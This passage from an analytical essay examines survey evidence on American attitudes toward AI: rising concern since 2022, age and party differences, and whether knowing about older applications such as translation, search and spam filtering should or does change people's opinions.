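| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% | 59% |

In 2021, about two people were mainly concerned about AI for every one who was mainly excited. By June 2026, the ratio was almost six to one. Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

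Gallup found a different trend. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The questions differ, so a person may think AI has done little harm so far and still worry about having more of it in her life. Still, Gallup's figures show that opinion can improve and then worsen within three years.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five 2026 surveys that used probability samples. All five found more negative than positive views, but the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, large numbers chose a middle answer and only 9% gave a positive one. In a Quinnipiac poll, where 89% took a side, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. Strong feelings were mostly negative.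 In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

Roser also cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question raised the idea, so some of these people may seldom think about it otherwise. For those who do think about it unprompted, the quality of today's translation apps is irrelevant to that concern.

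### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

Pew ran its 2022 survey just after ChatGPT's release and its next one in the summer of 2023. Concern about AI rose by 14 points between the two, after barely changing the year before, so the timing closely fits ChatGPT's arrival.

The rise in concern is harder to explain by people's use of ChatGPT. In July 2023, only 18% of adults had ever used it. For these users alone to account for a 14-point rise, nearly four in five of them would have had to change their minds. By February 2026, 44% of adults were using ChatGPT, yet overall concern that summer was the same as in 2023. If ChatGPT caused the rise, it probably did so mainly through what people heard about it, including warnings about what AI might do next. Such publicity would draw attention to AI in general, not just chatbots.

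ChatGPT also did not have the same effect everywhere. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that people in many of 24 other countries are less concerned about AI than Americans are, although people in much of the world can use the same chatbots.

Changes in wording are a poor explanation for the jump in concern. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" directly after an introduction that mentioned speech and pictures. But concern was almost the same in 2022 as in 2021, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys both used a similar introduction for another question.

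Worry about jobs is a more plausible explanation. It was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021, and the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026, while the share who saw more harm than good from AI rose by eight points. But overall opinion doesn't simply follow this worry, since Pew's measure of concern changed by only one point between 2024 and 2026 while the expectation of job losses rose by seven. Jobs and chatbots are also hard to separate as causes, because seeing a chatbot write a passable report may have made some people fear for their jobs.

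Distrust of companies explains how high concern about AI is better than it explains why that concern changes. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year but remained higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Data centres became a prominent complaint too late to explain the jump in 2023. They might have contributed to Gallup's more negative result in 2026, especially where people blame them for higher electricity bills. Pew's categories for the first type of AI that people think of don't include data centres, but this is weak evidence against their influence. A data centre is not a type of AI, and someone who thinks of ChatGPT first could still object mainly to data centres.

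Party politics has probably changed who is concerned. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, and that the gap had closed by 2025. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans. Given the overall figure of 52% in 2023, about 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats must have been mainly concerned that year. Concern then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats by about the same amount, so the average stayed flat.

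Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time. The rise among Democrats did not come from chatbots getting worse, so at least some of what people say about AI seems to reflect who is in charge of it.

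### Why young adults have become more negative

Using chatbots does not seem to make people like AI. In February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 or over. But the younger group was also more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48% compared with 35%), and about as likely to expect a positive one (14% compared with 15%). Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

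Young adults have only recently become more concerned about AI than people aged 50 to 64. Their concern rose with everyone else's in 2023, then rose again from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over the same two years, concern in the older group fell from 56% to 47%. Chatbot use grew in both groups, so that growth can't by itself explain either change.

Worry about jobs is probably a large part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In Gallup's surveys it rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The fear was even more common among people aged 45 to 59, at 84%. But a 22-year-old looking for a first job has more years of work ahead and less experience to offer an employer beyond what a chatbot can do.

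Young adults have also lost trust in the companies. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Their complaints are about generative AI, which they know well. While 25% say chatbots help their creativity, 20% say chatbots hurt it. McClain and Park add that young adults largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to come by.

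Young people can use chatbots more than older people without being more optimistic about AI, even if users of generative AI are more optimistic than non-users. In an invented example, 66% of young people use chatbots, and 18% of those users and 6% of young non-users expect AI to be good for society. The average for young people is then about 14%. If 23% of older people use chatbots, and 25% of those users and 12% of older non-users are optimistic, the average for older people is about 15%. Users are much more optimistic than non-users in both age groups, but the young are no more optimistic overall because young users are less optimistic than older users, and young non-users less optimistic than older non-users.

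A failure to recognise older applications is also unlikely to explain young adults' negative views of AI. In Pew's 2022 quiz, adults under 30 were far more likely than the oldest adults to know that playlist recommendations use AI. At the time, they were also the least concerned age group. They have since become much more worried about AI, though they presumably still know that playlists use it. They may give the older applications little weight, because someone who has always had a search engine has little reason to see it as a benefit of AI.

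## Whether knowing about older uses changes opinion, and whether it should

People who like AI often assume that others would like it too if they knew how much it already does for them. Young Americans seem to be evidence against this, but too many other things have changed for their case to settle the question. Researchers could test it better by comparing similar people who differ in what they know, or by telling a random half of a sample where AI is already used and then asking everyone what they think of it.

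### Knowledgeable people are less negative, but still negative

Among the 30% of Americans who got every question right in its 2022 quiz, Pew Research Center found that 31% were more concerned than excited about AI and 21% were more excited than concerned. Among all adults, the figures were 38% and 15%. The share of everyone else who were mainly concerned must therefore have been

(38 − 0.30 × 31) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 41%

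and the same calculation gives about 12% who were mainly excited. Concern led by 10 points among the top scorers and by about 29 points among the rest.

Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, teaching everyone to the level of the top scorers would have lowered concern only from 38% to 31%. By the following summer, concern had risen by 14 points, twice the size of that drop.

Knowledge probably didn't cause the whole difference, because people who did well on the quiz were also richer and better educated. Among upper-income Americans, 52% got every answer right, compared with 15% of lower-income Americans. In 2018, GovAI found that 57% of people with a four-year degree supported developing AI, compared with 29% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Support was 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people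 whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic, which would not depend on whether they know how spam filters work.

Comparing the opinions of people who know where AI is used with those of people who don't can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 graduates and 20 of 100 other people know where AI is used, and that 40% of the graduates and 20% of the others like AI, whether or not they know this. Of the 80 people who know, 28 like AI, or 35%. Of the 120 who don't, 32 like it, or 27%. Knowledge has no effect on opinion in this example, and the eight-point gap arises only because graduates are more likely both to know where AI is used and to like it.

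Pew's comparison does not adjust for education or income. GovAI adjusted for both and still found that support was 0.30 standard deviations higher among people with experience of computer science or programming, a bigger difference than for a degree (0.18) or a high income (0.16). Technical knowledge may therefore increase support by itself. But people who like computers are more likely to learn to program, and programmers in 2018 had good reason to expect AI to help their careers.

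### Using more AI, and working on it

In late 2024 Gallup compared people who had used five or six common AI-enabled products in the past week with those who had used fewer. The heavy users were more positive about AI's effect on medicine (63% expected it to be good) and more negative about its effect on misinformation (75% expected it to be bad). Norwegians who knew more about algorithms also had stronger opinions, both positive and negative.

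Gallup measured use, and someone can check a weather app and a map every morning without thinking of AI. Heavy use was also more common among graduates, richer households and the young. Youth would tend to make heavy users more pessimistic about some things, since 78% of young adults expected AI to harm job opportunities, compared with 45% of people aged 65 or over. Education and age could therefore push the comparison in opposite directions, and the raw percentages don't show how much the products themselves affect opinion.

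An older study, *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), found similarly mixed results in surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who were more familiar with AI were more likely to support driverless cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. People were also more reluctant about technology that would affect their own lives, especially if it took over something they were used to doing themselves.

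*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) compares 100 uses of AI. The uses people had more experience with tended to be the ones they found more acceptable, with correlations across uses between 0.68 and 0.73. Familiarity may make people more accepting, but it is equally possible that people avoid uses they find unacceptable and that companies don't sell many products for them. The five most familiar uses were activities such as drafting emails and thanking an AI assistant, so the result applies much more to chatbots than to search or translation.

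The people who build AI presumably know most about where it is used. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. Pew had earlier found a wider gap, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public favourable. Both gaps are large, but as with the German experts, part of each may be due to who chooses to work on AI. Even with their knowledge of AI, two-thirds of the practitioners in the 2026 survey did not have a favourable view.

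### The experiment inside a 2018 survey

Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes close to testing whether knowing about older uses changes opinion. Before asking 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing AI, they gave everyone a definition of AI and five examples of what it was already used for, drawn at random from a list of 14. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, five of the 14 were everyday consumer uses: translating over 100 languages, predicting Google searches, blocking spam, predicting purchases, and predicting what people will want to watch. The others included diagnosing diseases, running factories and detecting plagiarism.

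People were shown uses at random, so education and income can't have biased who saw which ones. About 126 people would have seen none of the five everyday uses, and about 406 would have seen three or more. Each use, such as translation, would have appeared on the lists of about 714 people and not on those of the other 1,286. A comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, half the difference associated with having a degree. If seeing translation on the list had made as large a difference as that associated with a degree, the survey should have detected it.

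Zhang and Dafoe report no such comparison in their chapter on general attitudes or their additional results. They seem to have randomised the list to keep any one set of examples from influencing the answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* gives the location of the public data, so if the file records which five uses each person saw, anyone could make the comparison in an afternoon.

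Advocates still couldn't learn from the answer whether mentioning everyday uses raises support compared with saying nothing, because everyone in the survey saw at least one use. A person who didn't see spam filtering saw something else, possibly skin cancer diagnosis, which people tend to like more. Everyday uses could therefore seem to lower support in this survey even if mentioning them would raise it.

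Overall, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, a much more favourable result than in most recent polls. AI was more popular then, so the difference shouldn't be credited to the list. Zhang and Dafoe cite two polls from about the same time with results at least as favourable, including one in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on life and work over ten years.

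### Reading about recommender systems

A 2026 experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, comes closer, although it was designed to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May, they recruited Americans online and asked them, among other things, whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society. Each person then read seven or eight pages of articles and answered the question again.

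Of the 815 people in the analysis, 381 read about recommender systems and 337 about large language models. The articles explained the technology without taking sides. Those on recommender systems described how these systems shape what people buy on Amazon, hear on Spotify and watch on Netflix, which is very close to what advocates of AI would like the public to learn. Half of each group read a version that described the software as an agent, and the other half read one that described it as a tool people use. Which version they read made little or no difference to their opinion of AI's impact.

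Hou and colleagues' main tests compare the two styles of writing, so they don't show whether the lesson on recommender systems improved anyone's opinion. It would help to compare the average change in opinion among its readers with the change among readers of the language-model articles, and the researchers have published their data. The articles on recommender systems told readers that such systems strongly influence what they buy, which some would find unpleasant, so they weren't purely promotional.

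The remaining 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its impact on society became clearly more negative. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means the results were that many times more probable if the reading had changed opinion than if it had not. Participants no doubt felt some pressure to answer in line with the articles. Still, an hour or less of reading can evidently change people's overall judgement of AI, at least for a few minutes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an equally forceful account of translation, search and spam filtering would make that judgement more positive.

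### What happens when a product is labelled as AI

Telling people that a product uses AI might also change what they think of the product. Most experiments on AI labels have measured only opinions of the product or the person using it, and those opinions usually get worse.

Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed Americans descriptions of products such as a smart television that were identical except that some mentioned artificial intelligence. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, particularly when a purchase seemed risky. Gursoy's explanation, in The Star's *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’* (2024), is that companies have to convince people of what AI adds to a product, and many can't see why a refrigerator or a vacuum cleaner should have it. It is easier to show what AI adds to a translation app, which is also free and which few people would consider a risky purchase.

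In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people place less trust in individuals and organisations, from professors to investment funds, that admit to using AI in their work than in those that don't mention it. In a related experiment, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults for their impressions of someone who had sent a message. By default, participants formed overly positive impressions. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* explains that they didn't suspect AI might have written the message. In these cases, recognising the AI takes credit away from a person without necessarily giving any to the AI.

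Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, analysed 1.48 million reviews of 422 phone apps, 200 of which had AI features. The apps with AI had lower ratings than the rest, by 0.4 of a standard deviation, or about 0.6 of a star. But after Kraishan controlled for whether a review mentioned AI, along with other features of the reviews, the apps with AI had higher ratings than the others. Kraishan concludes that users rate an app lower when they recognise the AI in it, and that the presence of AI alone does not lower ratings.

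That conclusion is too strong for the data. People may mention AI in a review because it has just annoyed them, just as they think of a spam filter when it loses a message. The bad experience would then cause both the mention and the low rating. Only 11.9% of reviews mentioned AI, which Kraishan takes as a sign that users often don't notice it, but reviewers complaining about a crash have no reason to bring up the recommendations, even if they noticed them. The paper's numbers also need checking. It reports a limit of 1,000 reviews per app, and even if that limit applied separately to Apple's and Google's stores, 422 apps would yield no more than 844,000 reviews.

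Labelling every spam filter and playlist as AI could therefore make people think less of those products, and nobody has shown that it would improve their opinion of AI.

### AI as magic

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more interested in using it, even though they don't think it is especially capable or ethical. The researchers argue that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, so they feel awe when it does something that appears to need human qualities. Someone who knows that a chatbot predicts one word after another may find its poem less astonishing.

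The result does not necessarily contradict Pew's, because Tully and colleagues asked about interest in using AI, while Pew asked about feelings towards its growing role in daily life. Someone who is eager to try a chatbot may still be uneasy about chatbots becoming common. An engineer who is relaxed about AI in general may not want it to write a birthday card.

If awe is part of AI's appeal, telling people that it has been sorting their junk mail for twenty years could make it seem less exciting, but also less frightening. Tully and colleagues found that the link between knowing less about AI and being more interested in it depended on tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities. Few people would say that of sorting junk mail, so learning about older applications may have little effect either way.

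### Do better-informed countries like AI more?

International polls appear to support the advocates. In the 2024 AI Monitor, a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. People in the enthusiastic countries were also more likely to say they know which products use AI.

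However, people who say they know something might not pass a quiz on it, and people in some countries are more likely than those in others to agree with any statement in a survey. That tendency alone would make the two answers correlate across countries. Ipsos also surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Tully and colleagues compared countries and found the reverse pattern, with more interest in AI where AI literacy was lower.

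People's attitude to science may explain more than their knowledge of products does. *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison across countries, found that the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI was a general belief that science and technology are beneficial, though its contribution was modest. Given one person who is favourable to AI and one who is not, the study's model would correctly identify which was which about two fewer times in every hundred without the question about science. But the pattern recurred in most places, and living in a country that expects good things from technology may well lead people both to welcome AI and to feel that they know about it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run a quiz like Pew's in many countries and include a question about science.

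### Whether a good record should count

The evidence so far concerns what would change people's minds, but whether older applications should change them depends on what the pollster asked.

Some poll questions are about what AI has done so far, such as whether it has done more good than harm. Someone who thinks only of chatbots when answering leaves out most of AI's history and probably most of its users. A fair answer has to include translation, search and spam filtering, counting roughly what machine learning added to each. For the same reason, it has to include the harms of older uses, which people who argue for counting the full record sometimes overlook. These include social media feeds that many of their users would pay to be rid of, and translators' loss of work.

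The opposing argument is that "AI" covers technologies too different to judge together. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles are bad for the environment, without noticing that some of them mean bicycles and others mean trucks. On this view, a good translation app gives people no reason to trust a chatbot.

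A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a person rates uses of AI from −2 to +2 and wants to predict how a new use will turn out from how an old one did. If ratings of both kinds have the same average and spread, her best straight-line prediction is

new use = average + r × (old use − average)

where r is the correlation between the two. With an average of 0 and an old use rated +2, she should expect +1.4 from the new one if r is 0.7, but only +0.2 if r is 0.1. Nobody has measured r for translation apps and chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument amounts to saying that it is close to zero for many pairs of things that people call AI.

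One reply is that the old and new products are no longer separate. Chatbots descend from a translation program, and Google Translate now partly runs on the same family of models as Google's chatbot. In *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026), Epoch AI had to ask people who chose products such as Gemini or Copilot a further question about how they had reached them, because the companies build these tools into existing services. Someone who praises a translation app today may be praising a large language model without knowing it, and in that case the praise should count in an assessment of generative AI.

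This reply works well for translation but badly as a general argument. Similar techniques can have very different effects, as recommendation does on Netflix and in a social media feed, so a shared design is a poor guide to whether a product is good for people. Adding newer AI to an old product can also make the product's record a less reliable guide. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries above the search results affected what people thought about health questions, such as whether to drink raw milk. Someone who trusts these summaries because the links below them have been useful for twenty years is relying on the record of a different product.

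Older applications support only narrow conclusions about chatbots. The success of machine translation is good evidence that a chatbot can translate a letter, and some evidence that it can handle similar tasks, such as summarising one. It provides very little evidence about whether a teenager should confide in a chatbot.

Translation is evidence about how AI affects jobs, although critics say otherwise. It is one of the few cases in which economists have had more than a decade to measure what happens when software becomes able to do skilled work. Many people gained a little, and demand for translators fell. Other occupations may go differently, but studying translation would not make a person who worries about jobs worry less.

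Older products are also evidence of how companies behave, whether or not their technology resembles newer AI. How Google has run its search engine, or Meta its news feed, bears on how far to trust either company with more powerful technology. People who distrust AI because they distrust its makers may already be drawing on this record.

The inference is weakest for advanced systems that might escape human control. A spam filter is safe largely because it only reads a message and produces a score, and cannot act on any plan of its own. Those reasons don't apply to a system that can, but people's opinions of AI in general still extend to such systems to some extent. In 2018, GovAI found a correlation of 0.61 between support for developing AI and support for developing machines that could outperform people at almost all paid work, although average support for the latter was about a quarter of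 a point lower on a five-point scale. If a campaign about spam filters and playlists made people more favourable towards AI in general, it would probably also make them somewhat more favourable towards advanced systems, even though spam filters provide almost no evidence about those systems.

The broad meaning of "AI" is hard to avoid in law. Someone who wants to ban, tax or slow down AI needs to know whether the measure would cover her translation app. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers trained spam filters, though it places hardly any obligations on them. A voter who has only chatbots in mind could support a rule that also covers software she would be sorry to lose. Telling her so before she votes would be useful whether or not it changed her opinion of AI.
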